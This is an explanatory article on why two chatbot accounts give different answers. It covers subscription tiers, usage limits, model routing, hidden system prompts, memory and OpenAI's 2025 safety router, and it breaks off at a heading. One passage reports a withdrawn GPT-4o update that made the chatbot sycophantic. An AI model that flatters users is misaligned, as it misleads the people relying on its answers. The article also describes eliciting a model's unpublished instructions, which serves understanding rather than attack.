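# Why two chatbot accounts can behave differently: subscription, routing, region, experiments and safety flags

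## What a chatbot provider attaches to an account

When a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini gives someone a strange answer, people often check it by sending the same prompt from another person's account. Suppose a chatbot refuses to summarise a contract for one employee of a firm but summarises it for her colleague. The firm may pay for his account and not hers, or the provider (the company that runs the chatbot) may be testing a new version on half of its users, including her. The chatbot may also be responding to something odd it has picked up about her over months of use.

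Users of OpenAI's forum have reported differences between accounts. In *Account guardrails are blocking OPEN-DOMAIN text ((urgent))*, a user complains that ChatGPT refused to reproduce a text on one account, while other people got it in full from the same prompt minutes later. The user could not tell from the error messages whether the cause was a content policy, a flag on the account, a usage limit or a regional rule. The thread *CustomGPT behaves completly different on different plus accounts* describes a custom chatbot that behaved differently on an internship account and a personal one, despite identical instructions. Both are unverified reports from single users, though the first user names several factors that can cause such differences.

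Testers cannot look inside the service, so they check whether a fault is specific to one account by sending the same prompts from a second, called a control account. When a chatbot with memory goes wrong for only one person, the notes it has saved about that person are an obvious possible cause, and an account without them shows how the chatbot behaves otherwise. The comparison works to the extent that the two accounts are alike in everything else. They often differ more than they appear to, because the provider attaches a good deal to an account besides notes about its user.

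### The path of a message

Providers do not publish everything that happens between a user sending a prompt and receiving an answer. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) reconstruct this process from the outside as nine layers. They did this for an audit of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March to May 2026, in which they sent identical prompts through each chat interface and its matching API. An API lets programmers call a model without the chat product around it.

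A message arrives with the identity of the account that sent it, and the service looks up what it holds on that account. The audit's list for this layer includes the subscription tier, the experiment group and the feature flags, which turn a function on for some accounts and not for others, as in a staged rollout. This layer also includes the account's country and any trust-and-safety flag, which tightens or loosens what the account may do. The service can look up all of this before any model processes the message, though most of it takes effect later.

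An account's plan determines which models are available, and an automatic router may then choose among them. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described one such router in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT could switch to a model built to handle them and later switch back, choosing the model message by message. Two people on the same plan could therefore type the same sentence and reach different models if one had already been discussing something painful.

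The service places the user's message inside a longer text before sending it to the chosen model. This text opens with the system prompt, a set of instructions from the provider that the user usually does not see. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, as of autumn 2026, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with a system prompt that supplies current information, such as which Claude models exist, and encourages certain behaviours. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including those with search on, use unpublished versions, so turning on search changes the chatbot's instructions as well as its tools.

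A paragraph in the system prompt can determine what an answer contains. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the published prompts for two successive models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. The newer prompt has a long passage against reproducing lyrics, a rule against drawing known characters and an instruction to keep answers brief. It also has a worked example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and the model declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison entered the parent's request and got the example's reply almost word for word.

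He also asked the model about a tool that is no longer in the published prompt. The model described further blocks of instructions on memory, past chats, search and files that the service adds depending on which features are switched on in the session. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one fits Anthropic's statement that unpublished versions exist. In April 2026 Willison had already pointed out that the published prompts leave out the tool descriptions Claude receives.

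In the 2026 audit, Wang and colleagues tried to measure the system prompt's effect by adding publicly circulated versions of the hidden prompts to otherwise bare API calls. Repeated answers to the same question then agreed 95.4% of the time, down from 97.2% and close to the 94.8% measured in the chat interfaces. The average accuracy gap between interface and API barely changed, at 6.4 percentage points compared with 6.5. Since the circulated texts may be incomplete or out of date, the test probably understates the effect of the real prompts.

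Material about the user goes into the same assembled text. This includes custom instructions, which are the standing guidance a user writes for the chatbot. OpenAI says that relevant information from past chats may also be added to new ones. The model then writes its answer and may call tools, such as web search, as it does so. The tools available to an account can depend on the plan, the country and the progress of a rollout. Filters may check the answer before the interface displays it, and a trust-and-safety flag can make these checks stricter or more lenient.

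What a provider adds around the model seems to affect how well it performs. Across nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), chat interfaces scored an average of 3.4 percentage points below the matching APIs. On WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what an ambiguous word refers to, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in the chat interface. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that each pair ran the same version of the model, so part of the gap may come from differences between versions.

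### Sampling variation

Two identical accounts can get different answers to the same question because a language model picks its words partly at random. This is called sampling variation. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and more than one token may be plausible. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned", which can continue with "right", "around" or "back", and explains that the same question may get different answers for this reason.

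At each step the model gives every candidate token a score. The service converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The probability of token i is exp(s_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(s_j / T) over all candidates j, where s_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

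In practice, a model set to temperature zero often does not give the same answer to the same prompt every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that an open model asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

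The cause was the load on the server. A server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other people are sending requests at that moment, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of numbers. The order affects the result because computers round as they add. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Once the researchers had rewritten the routines so that the order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. A user of a consumer chatbot cannot rewrite these routines, and generally cannot set the temperature either.

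The 94.8% agreement in the chat interfaces means that in roughly one pair of runs in twenty, the same system got the same question right once and wrong once. Agreement varied widely, and was only 77.5% for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande. Wang and colleagues rotated their runs among several accounts on the same plan, so these figures also include any hidden differences between those accounts, and pure sampling variation may have been smaller. However, the figures reflect only whether answers were right or wrong, and two correct answers can still read quite differently.

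### The provider's settings and the chatbot's notes

Provider-side account state is everything the provider has attached to an account that changes how the service answers the account's prompts, except what the chatbot has learned about the user. User-adaptive state is information from or about the user that the chatbot carries over to tailor its answers, such as saved memories, past chats and custom instructions. As of October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, this can also include files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region.

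The information a provider attaches to an account can determine which features for adapting to the user are available. In 2026, OpenAI released a memory system called Dreaming, which automatically builds a picture of the user from past conversations. It went first to paying Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, with free users and other countries due to follow over the coming weeks. For a while, two people with similar chat histories could have chatbots that remembered them differently.

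Both kinds of state can also appear together in the text that the model reads. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a security researcher's post from May 2025, describes what ChatGPT was given at the time. This included notes on the user's interests, along with the plan, the age of the account in weeks, the country, the type of device and whether the screen was in dark mode. The evidence is ChatGPT's own output on two accounts, and the researcher warns that the model may have made some of it up. His main account had eight notes on past topics, while a test account had none.

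Stored information about a user can apparently change a chatbot's answers considerably. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compares answers from repeated API calls, which carry no memory of a user, with answers that 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States got by pasting the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. Asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of the API answers and 35% of the users' answers. The paper attributes the difference to personalization, but the design cannot quite show that, because the users' prompts also passed through a system prompt that the API calls lacked, and their accounts may have differed in plan or experiment group. A side experiment offers some support for the paper's explanation, since adding only an invented description of the user to the API calls produced answers at least as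 varied as those of the real users. The models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both old by now, so the exact percentages should not be applied to current products.

### Telling them apart

A tester can classify an item attached to an account by checking whether it remains after the user deletes all memories and chats, whether the user can see or change it, and whether a new user on the same plan in the same country would also have it.

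| | Survives deletion? | User can see or change it? | New user, same plan and country, has it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A saved memory | No | Yes | No |
| A paid plan | Yes | Yes, by paying or cancelling | Yes |
| A model update for everyone | Yes | Seldom | Yes, as does everyone else |

Deletion is the main way to separate saved memories, which disappear, from things that stay with the account, such as the plan. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and when a user turns off the use of past chats, the information drawn from them may remain on OpenAI's systems for up to 30 days. A temporary chat in the "Unpersonalized" setting is quicker because it leaves out existing memories, custom instructions and plugins, while the restrictions on the account still apply.

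A few things don't fit neatly into one category. Even with memory off, OpenAI makes limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, so something a user once wrote may still affect answers after every visible note is gone. The age a provider infers from how someone uses the account is also hard to categorize.

Whether the user can see an influence is a weaker guide to whether it comes from the provider's side or the user's. Users can see their plan, but it belongs to the provider's side. OpenAI says that its summary of what ChatGPT remembers may omit details, and that the list of sources under an answer may not show every factor that shaped it, so a hidden influence could come from either side.

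The question about a new user helps identify the state that a tester can match by taking the same plan in the same country. The answer is "no" for an experiment group or a trust-and-safety flag, because each belongs to a particular account and a new user would have the same one only by chance. That alone does not make either one user-adaptive.

An update that reaches everyone is a change over time and isn't attached to any account. It can look like provider-side account state because it remains after a user deletes memories and also reaches new users, but it reaches new users on every plan and in every country. Fortune (2023) reported on a Stanford study in which ChatGPT's results differed vastly between March and June of that year. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, explained that tuning a model to do better at some tasks can make it worse at others. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update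 to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the chatbot sycophantic, or too eager to flatter and agree. Willison (2025) noted that GPT-4o had by then gone through five major updates since its launch. Deleting memories would not have stopped the flattery, and a colleague who tried the same prompt on the same day would probably have seen it too. A colleague who tried a week later might not have, and both users could easily have blamed their accounts for the difference.

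## Subscription tier

An account's subscription tier is its plan, such as free, paid or business. A tester can usually learn the plan by asking the account's owner, so it is the easiest provider-side account state to match. However, a plan changes several things at once, and two accounts on the same plan can still reach different models. For example, one user may have sent more messages that day, or an employer may have switched a model off.

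### What a plan changes

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, as of 4 December 2026, people on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, get GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and least expensive model in its family. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers who select GPT-6 get GPT-6 Sol. Pro, Business and Enterprise also offer GPT-6 Pro in chat, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. Subscribers on plans above Go can't select Luna in an ordinary chat and free users can't select Sol, so a tester can't set a free account and a Plus account to the same model.

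Claude's plans have more models in common. In November 2026 Anthropic listed its Sonnet and Haiku models on every plan and Opus on all the paid ones, so a tester can compare a free account with a paid one by selecting Sonnet on both. Fable models are not on the free plan and cost extra on Pro, while Max and Ultra subscribers can use up to half of their weekly limit on them. In April 2026 Google offered all Gemini users the same three choices (Fast, Thinking and Pro), with different usage limits for each plan.

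OpenAI's documents are inconsistent about which model free users get. The 7 October 2026 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* says free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna from 8 October, but the December article says they get GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI may have changed its plans, or one of the documents may be out of date.

The default model matters as much as the list, because many people never open the model menu. On ChatGPT's paid plans, a user who leaves the menu on "Latest" moves to each new model as it arrives, while a user who picked GPT-5.6 Sol by name stays on it. On 21 November 2026, OpenAI still kept GPT-6.2 out of ordinary chats. By 4 December, OpenAI was rolling it out to them, and "Latest" used it for accounts that had it. Two Plus accounts could therefore have started using different models within two weeks without either user changing a setting. Android Authority reported in May 2026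 that Gemini keeps a user's choice of model from one session to the next, so a choice made weeks ago can still affect today's test.

Plans also limit how long a model can reason before it answers. ChatGPT's thinking levels run from Instant through Medium and High to Extra High. Plus stops at High, while Pro, Business and Enterprise include Extra High. Since GPT-6 Sol handles Medium and High on all four plans, a Plus account can serve as a control for a Pro account at those levels, at least for short prompts. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, ChatGPT can add reasoning automatically when a Business user selects Instant, depending on a setting called "Higher intelligence". Plus and Pro users do not have that setting on the web, so "Instant" may involve different amounts of reasoning on different plans.

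The size of the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once, can affect a chatbot's answers about long documents. Gemini's window was 32,000 tokens for free users (around 50 pages, according to 9to5Google), 128,000 on AI Plus and 1 million on AI Pro. If a free user and an AI Plus user upload the same 120-page lease and ask about a clause on page 90, the lease fits within the AI Plus window, but the free account may answer without taking that page into account. Google warns that answers can miss details when the material exceeds the window.

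ChatGPT's context window has also varied by plan. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, the Instant model could take in 16,000 tokens on the free plan, 32,000 on Plus and Business, and 128,000 on Pro and Enterprise. The December article on GPT-6 gives no sizes by plan, so a tester who works with long files can't assume that Plus and Pro have the same window. Claude's window is up to 1 million tokens on every plan, depending on the model. Anthropic says Claude summarises the earlier part of a very long chat when the user has code execution switched on. Two people with the same plan and model may therefore get different answers late in a conversation if Claude is working from a summary for only one of them.

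Some tools come only with certain plans. Free ChatGPT accounts have web search and image generation, as Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) describes, but uploading an audio file requires a paid plan. Claude's free plan includes web search and memory but lacks Research and the Chrome extension. The model that answers a spoken question can also depend on the plan. Since September 2026, OpenAI has given Go users a smaller voice model, GPT-Live-1 mini, and Plus users the full GPT-Live-1.

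The plan can also affect how much a chatbot remembers. When OpenAI launched Go, it promised longer memory than on the free plan. In May 2026 it announced memory improvements for Plus and Pro that would make answers more personalised over time. But in June 2026 memory did not work at all with GPT-5.5 Pro, the most capable model. A subscriber who switched to that model and saw a fault disappear could not have known whether the better model or the lack of memory had fixed it.

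Ads are a more superficial difference between tiers. In April 2026 OpenAI began showing ads to free and Go users in Australia, New Zealand and Canada, while Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education accounts had none. An ad can make two screenshots look different even when the answers match, so a tester should compare the text of the answers.

### Personal plans compared

The table compares personal plans and gives the date of the information for each. The allowances are relative, so a "5x" from one provider can't be compared with a "5x" from another.

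| Plan | Models in ordinary chat | Allowance | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free and Go | GPT-5.6 Luna | Unlimited everyday text chats | OpenAI, 4 December 2026 |
| ChatGPT Plus | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol; GPT-6.2 rolling out | Limits on thinking | OpenAI, 4 December 2026 |
| ChatGPT Pro | As Plus, with Extra High thinking and the Pro models | Separate limits on Pro models | OpenAI, 4 December 2026 |
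| Claude Free | Sonnet, Haiku | "Limited" | Anthropic, 9 November 2026 |
| Claude Pro | Adds Opus; Fable at extra cost | 1x | Anthropic, 9 November 2026 |
| Claude Max | Adds Fable | 5x | Anthropic, 9 November 2026 |
| Claude Ultra | As Max | 10x per week | Anthropic, 9 November 2026 |
| Gemini without a plan | Fast, Thinking, Pro | Standard | Google, April and May 2026 |
| Google AI Plus | The same | 2x standard | Google, April and May 2026 |
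| Google AI Pro | The same | 4x standard | Google, April and May 2026 |
| Google AI Ultra | The same, and Deep Think | 5x or 20x AI Pro | Google, April and May 2026 |

Google now promises Ultra subscribers the "highest access" to several Gemini 4 models. It has changed the list at least once. One version includes a model called Neon in place of Argon, which Google lists elsewhere.

Plan names are a poor guide to what an account gets. ChatGPT Pro costs $100, $200 or $500 a month, while Google's AI Pro costs $19.99 in the United States. Google's AI Ultra comes in two versions, and the more expensive one has four times the allowance of the cheaper one, so a tester should record the price as well as the plan name.

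### When an allowance runs out

An account that has used up its allowance may get answers from a fallback model, which is usually smaller. Under OpenAI's rules from June 2026, for example, Plus and Go subscribers could send up to 160 messages with GPT-5.5 every three hours, after which their chats switched to a mini version of the model until the limit reset.

In a hypothetical case, a Plus subscriber starts work at nine and at ten asks ChatGPT to find the two mistakes in a spreadsheet formula. GPT-5.5 finds both. She sends her 160th message at 10:45. When she pastes the same prompt into a new chat at eleven, the mini model finds only one mistake. A few minutes later, a colleague who is also on Plus but has sent only three messages all morning tries the prompt, and ChatGPT finds both.

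The two accounts have the same plan and settings, and differ only in how much their owners have used them that morning. If she suspects ChatGPT's memory and deletes everything it has saved, her next answer will still come from the mini model. If she doesn't test again until the limit has reset, the full model will answer, and she may wrongly conclude that deleting the saved memories fixed the problem. She could avoid this mistake by waiting for the reset before deleting anything.

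A tester can't always choose the fallback model directly. In March 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who had reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking, but left it out of the model menu. Free and Go users could use it through a "Thinking" option. A paying user who had reached the limit could therefore get the same model as a free user, while the account still showed a paid plan.

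As of December 2026, Free and Go users have unlimited everyday text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse, so the old 160-message limit no longer explains a sudden change on a Go account. OpenAI says only that when a subscriber reaches a thinking limit, ChatGPT "may continue with another available model". For the $200 Pro plan, it specifies that once the weekly limit on GPT-6 Pro runs out, ChatGPT automatically switches to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium, which is from an older family of models and set to a moderate thinking level.

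Testing an account can use up its message allowance. In October 2026, a Standard seat in ChatGPT Business included 15 Pro messages a month, shared between GPT-6 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. A tester who started with the full allowance, sent ten prompts and then repeated them would run out halfway through the second round.

Reaching a usage limit is easier to notice with Claude. Anthropic says that a user who reaches it can wait, upgrade or buy usage credits to continue, and it doesn't describe an automatic switch to a smaller model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Max and Ultra users who have used up their Fable allowance can pay to continue or switch to another Claude model themselves.

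In April 2026, Google told Gemini users who had reached a limit on Thinking or Pro that they could continue the same chat with Fast. The following month, Android Authority reported that Gemini might switch to a lighter model automatically. From 17 May, Google replaced fixed numbers of prompts with limits based on computing power, which refresh every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit. The number of messages sent is therefore now a poor guide to how much of the allowance is left. Android Authority's *Gemini user hits 5-hour usage cap after a single prompt, Google responds* describes an AI Pro subscriber who showed on video that one failed request for a video had used his entire five-hour allowance. Google soon adjusted the system. Thurrott (2026) reported that Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, said on 29 May that prompts to the Flash-Lite model should be free.

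Accounts on the same plan can have different allowances even before anyone sends a message. Anthropic assigns each account its own day and time for the weekly reset, so two Claude Pro accounts with identical habits may have different amounts left on the same day. Google applied its new limits only to adults, so younger users kept the old ones. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, people who had the $200 plan in the last week of September 2026 kept a larger allowance than new subscribers paying the same price. This difference lasted about a month, until OpenAI raised the lower allowance to match on 29 October, in an announcement about Work and Codex, its tools for longer tasks and programming.

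### Business and education accounts

Companies, schools and universities often manage their accounts together in a workspace, where an administrator can change what a plan offers. Two people with ChatGPT Enterprise may therefore have different models. OpenAI lets administrators in Business and Enterprise workspaces control which models members can use. Owners of Enterprise and education workspaces must enable some models before anyone can use them, and can enable them for a particular role. A lecturer and a student at the same university could therefore have different choices, so a second account from the same workspace would be a poor control.

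Administrators can also change the default. In March 2026, OpenAI let Enterprise customers send automatic requests to GPT-5.4 mini by default. An employee who didn't choose a model from the menu could then have used a smaller model than someone at another company on the same plan.

On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner controls which models are available. In Enterprise workspaces, Fable 5.2 is off at launch until an administrator enables it. Seven days after launch, unless an administrator has opted out, Anthropic adds it to every role that already has a Fable model and switches any default set to a Fable model to Fable 5.2. An employee could therefore get a different answer on the eighth day even though nobody at the company had changed anything.

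Team and Enterprise administrators can also set instructions for the whole organisation, and these probably affect answers much as a user's custom instructions do. If a law firm tells Claude to avoid giving definite conclusions, every lawyer may get cautious answers that they would not get from a personal account. Enterprise search and connectors to outside services can also give Claude material that a personal account lacks.

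Message limits and model access also depend on the type of seat. A Premium seat in ChatGPT Business includes 50 Pro messages a week, compared with 15 a month on a Standard seat. On Claude Team, premium seats include Fable, while people on standard seats pay for it separately. The Gemini limits in the table apply only to personal accounts, because Google publishes separate rules for work and school accounts.

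A tester should check the memory settings on a workspace account directly, because the plan's name does not show whether memory is on. It also helps to ask which workspace the person was using. OpenAI lets someone keep a personal Pro subscription alongside a Business workspace, so one person may use both plans on the same day without really noticing which is open.

### Free and paid answers

Paying users presumably get better answers on some tasks because they get better models, but the size of the difference is less certain. In August 2026 OpenAI published results from an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions that called for factual detail. Answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna, the free model, and about 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol, the paid model, than with GPT-5.5 Instant.

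This gap is smaller than the price difference might suggest. If GPT-5.5 Instant made factual errors in 20 out of 100 answers, Luna would have made them in about 8 and Sol in about 6. Someone who sent ten prompts from a free account and ten from a paid one would have little chance of noticing the difference. The gap could be much larger on tasks this test did not cover, such as long calculations or programming.

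OpenAI tested its own models and did not compare free and paid accounts. Real accounts also differ in their context windows, tools and memory, any of which could widen the gap. The 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues used real chat interfaces but covered only one plan per provider. Neither study measured what a free user would gain by paying. A controlled comparison would send the same prompts at the same times from several free and several paid accounts, with memory off, and have someone grade the answers without knowing which account they came from.

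Some subscribers worry instead that the provider is secretly serving them a weakened copy of the model they pay for. A provider could do this, for example by storing the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. The plan documents show only that different plans get different models, thinking levels and context windows, and that a subscriber who reaches a limit may get a smaller model. Anthropic also gives Max and Ultra users priority access when traffic is high, but this does not imply that other users get a worse copy.

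To support the claim of a degraded copy, a tester would first have to rule out these documented causes. They would need accounts with the same model selected, the same thinking level and plenty of allowance left, and would have to send many questions with checkable answers over several days. The difference between plans would also have to be clearly larger than the difference between two accounts on the same plan. To show that the model has got worse over time, the tester would need answers saved from before the supposed decline and a record of the model's name, since "Latest" may now refer to a new model.

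Even a large, repeatable gap between tiers would not show that they run different models, since different system prompts or tools could also produce it. Comparing the chatbot with the API would not identify the cause either, because the two may run different versions of the model. Strong evidence would have to come from the provider, such as a statement or records of which version served each request.

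### What to record

Before sending the first prompt, a tester should write down each account's plan and price. ChatGPT Pro subscribers can find theirs under "My Plan" in the settings. For a workspace account, the tester should also record the seat type and the user's role, and ask the administrator which models and tools are enabled and whether the organisation has set its own instructions.

The tester should record the selected model and thinking level next to every answer, because either can change during a test. If the selected model is "Latest", the tester should also record the version shown in the menu and the date. ChatGPT's mobile apps have let users stay signed in to two accounts since October 2026, which makes it easier to run prompts side by side but also to send one from the wrong account.

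The remaining allowance is worth checking before and after each batch of prompts. According to Anthropic, the "Usage" page in Claude's settings shows paying users how much of their session and weekly limits they have used. Gemini also has a usage page, and ChatGPT shows when an allowance resets, if that information is available. If either account reaches a limit partway through a batch, the tester should set aside the later answers and repeat those prompts once the limit has reset.

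## Model routing

Two accounts with the same plan, the same model selected and plenty of allowance left can still get answers from different models. Routing is the provider's automatic choice of which model answers a message. A router might send a request for a synonym to a small, fast model and a tax calculation to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

Request-level routing depends on the message, while account-level routing depends on a property of the account, such as its plan, its workspace's settings or a trust-and-safety flag. A tester needs to know which kind applies, because account-level routing can produce a difference between two accounts that persists however often the tester repeats the prompt.

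### What a router can read

If a router chooses a model based only on the message, a given prompt has the same probability of going to the reasoning model from every account. If two people each send that prompt a hundred times, the reasoning model will answer about equally often for both, so any consistent difference between their results must have another cause.

Suppose the router also takes the subscription plan into account, so that the probability p of sending a question to the reasoning model is 0.8 for one account and 0.2 for the other. If the reasoning model answers the question correctly 90% of the time and the fast model 60%, the first account would get a correct answer 84% of the time and the second 66%. The gap equals the difference in p multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the two models (0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18), and repeating the question more times would make it clearer.

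Even a request-level router makes single comparisons less reliable. If it sends a given prompt to one of two models with probability p and to the other the rest of the time, two people who each send the prompt once reach different models with probability 2p(1 − p). That is about 2% when p is 0.01, but 50% when p is 0.5, as it might be for a moderately difficult question near the router's decision boundary. The router can choose different models for the same text because of the rounding effects that also make a model's answers vary, or because the provider updated the router between the two tests. An extra line in one copy of the prompt could also change the choice.

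A router that reads earlier turns of a conversation should treat two accounts alike in new chats, but may treat them differently in existing ones, for example if one user has already been discussing something painful. Saved memories could have a similar effect if the service passes them to the router. Deleting them could then change which model responds, as well as the information that model receives.

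### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI made routing a central part of ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a deeper reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chooses between them in real time. The router considered the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the tools needed and any explicit sign of what the user wanted, such as "think hard about this".

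None of the listed factors is a property of the account, so routing depended mostly on the individual request, although "conversation type" could also cover earlier turns. Small differences in wording could therefore matter a good deal. If one person pasted in a logic puzzle and a colleague added "think hard" to the end of the same puzzle, they might have reached different models while believing they had used the same prompt.

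OpenAI trained the router continuously on when users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct. A prompt that went to the fast model one week could therefore go to the reasoning model the next. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had thought GPT-5 was a single model, and that many critics blamed the router for the backlash after the launch.

OpenAI has since withdrawn most of this switching, one group of plans at a time. In December 2025 it removed the router for free users and those on the $5 subscription, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which relied on reporting by WIRED. These users got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they chose another model. The router may have chosen models based only on messages, but whether an account had a router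 now depended on its plan, which amounts to account-level routing for a tester comparing a free account with a Plus account.

In mid-2026, ChatGPT could still switch a request from Instant to Thinking when a user had selected GPT-5.5 Instant, and Enterprise and education workspaces had an "Auto" option that did the same. On 14 September 2026, OpenAI retired the automatic switch for Plus and Pro users worldwide. On those plans, asking ChatGPT to "think harder", which OpenAI once gave as an example of how to steer the router, no longer changes the thinking level.

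Business accounts kept automatic reasoning, while Enterprise and education accounts mostly lost it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* lists an exception for workspaces set up for specialised medical routing, and says legacy models may still route requests for safety or for personal finance features. The table shows each plan's status and the date of OpenAI's information.

| ChatGPT plan | Automatic switch for harder questions | Automatic switch for safety | Date |
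|---|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | None described; users can select "Think" | Not stated | 27 November 2026 |
| Plus and Pro | No | Yes | 17 October 2026 |
| Business | Yes, depending on the "Higher intelligence" setting | Not stated | 30 October 2026 |
| Enterprise and Edu | No, except with specialised medical routing | Possible on legacy models | 22 November 2026 |

A tester comparing a Plus account with a Business account should select Medium on both, because ChatGPT may add reasoning for only one of them when Instant is selected.

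These controls may soon change again. According to TechRadar's *Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone*, OpenAI is merging ChatGPT's Chat and Work tabs from December 2026, starting with a small group of Pro users. Some of those users complained that ordinary chats had begun to read like Work replies. When TechRadar's writer asked "How are you?" in the two existing modes, Chat gave a chatty reply with an emoji and Work gave a plain one. A tester should therefore record the tab as well as the model, and check whether either account has the merged version.

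### The safety router of September 2025

OpenAI also began to route messages for safety. On 2 September 2025, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which its system detects signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. It chose reasoning models because, in its own tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

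Later that month, users noticed that ChatGPT's manner changed when a conversation became personal, even though the model menu still showed the model they had chosen. On 27 September, a user posted on X what appeared to be evidence from ChatGPT's web traffic that a hidden switcher was redirecting messages. Nick Turley replied with the statement described earlier about temporary, message-by-message switching (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He confirmed that OpenAI had started testing a safety router and promised that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

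Turley's description, "sensitive and emotional topics", was broader than the one OpenAI had given at the start of the month and could include much more than acute distress. The heise article *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger the switch.

Many paying users were angry about the model switching. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, described long Reddit threads of complaints and noted that users could not turn the switching off or easily see when it happened. One subscriber called the model picker "basically UI theater". The Decoder reported that critics found the system patronising and thought it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone.

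The most detailed account of what triggered the switch comes from a user, Lex (2025). *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* examines 48 ChatGPT interactions and the data the service sent to the browser. In some of them, this data showed that an automatic switcher was on and listed the answering model as "gpt-5-chat-safety", a name OpenAI had not published.

Lex had given the chatbot a persona called Nexus. The message "Distil that last reply for me" went to the ordinary GPT-5 model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. Lex concluded that the router reacted to affection and to questions about the chatbot's persona, whether or not the user was in distress.

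OpenAI confirmed that it was switching models on emotional topics, but the model name and list of triggers that Lex reported remain unconfirmed. Lex's analysis covers one person's conversations, and a language model helped sort the data. The two requests for a summary came at different points in a conversation, so earlier turns may have affected the result. The Decoder repeated Lex's findings and mentioned a second model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", which users linked to requests for possibly illegal help. Its account of the triggers relies on Lex, so it is not independent confirmation.

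If Lex was even partly right, the router could easily have misled someone comparing their account with a control account. Suppose a man has chatted warmly with ChatGPT for months, and one evening it turns formal. A friend pastes his last message into a new chat, where it reads like an ordinary request and goes to the selected model. She gets a friendly answer, so he suspects that ChatGPT has saved something bad about him. The router may simply have responded to the affectionate messages earlier in his conversation. He could test this by pasting the message into a new chat of his own before deleting any memories.

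Within weeks, OpenAI changed where it sent these messages. On 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model to better recognise and support people in distress, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update cut responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80%. CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions* (2025) reported that ChatGPT would now route sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a fast model, instead of the slower reasoning model originally planned. People who had selected another model, such as GPT-4o, would presumably have noticed the switch most.

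OpenAI's disclosure improved somewhat over the following year. In October 2025 the company repeated that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. By autumn 2026, both its release notes and its help article on models mentioned that ChatGPT could still switch models automatically for safety, so subscribers no longer had to learn this from a post on X. Neither described a notice in the chat when a switch took place. By 27 November the sentence about switching had disappeared from the help article. That doesn't show that switching has ended, so testers should assume it may still happen.

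### When a safeguard stops a message

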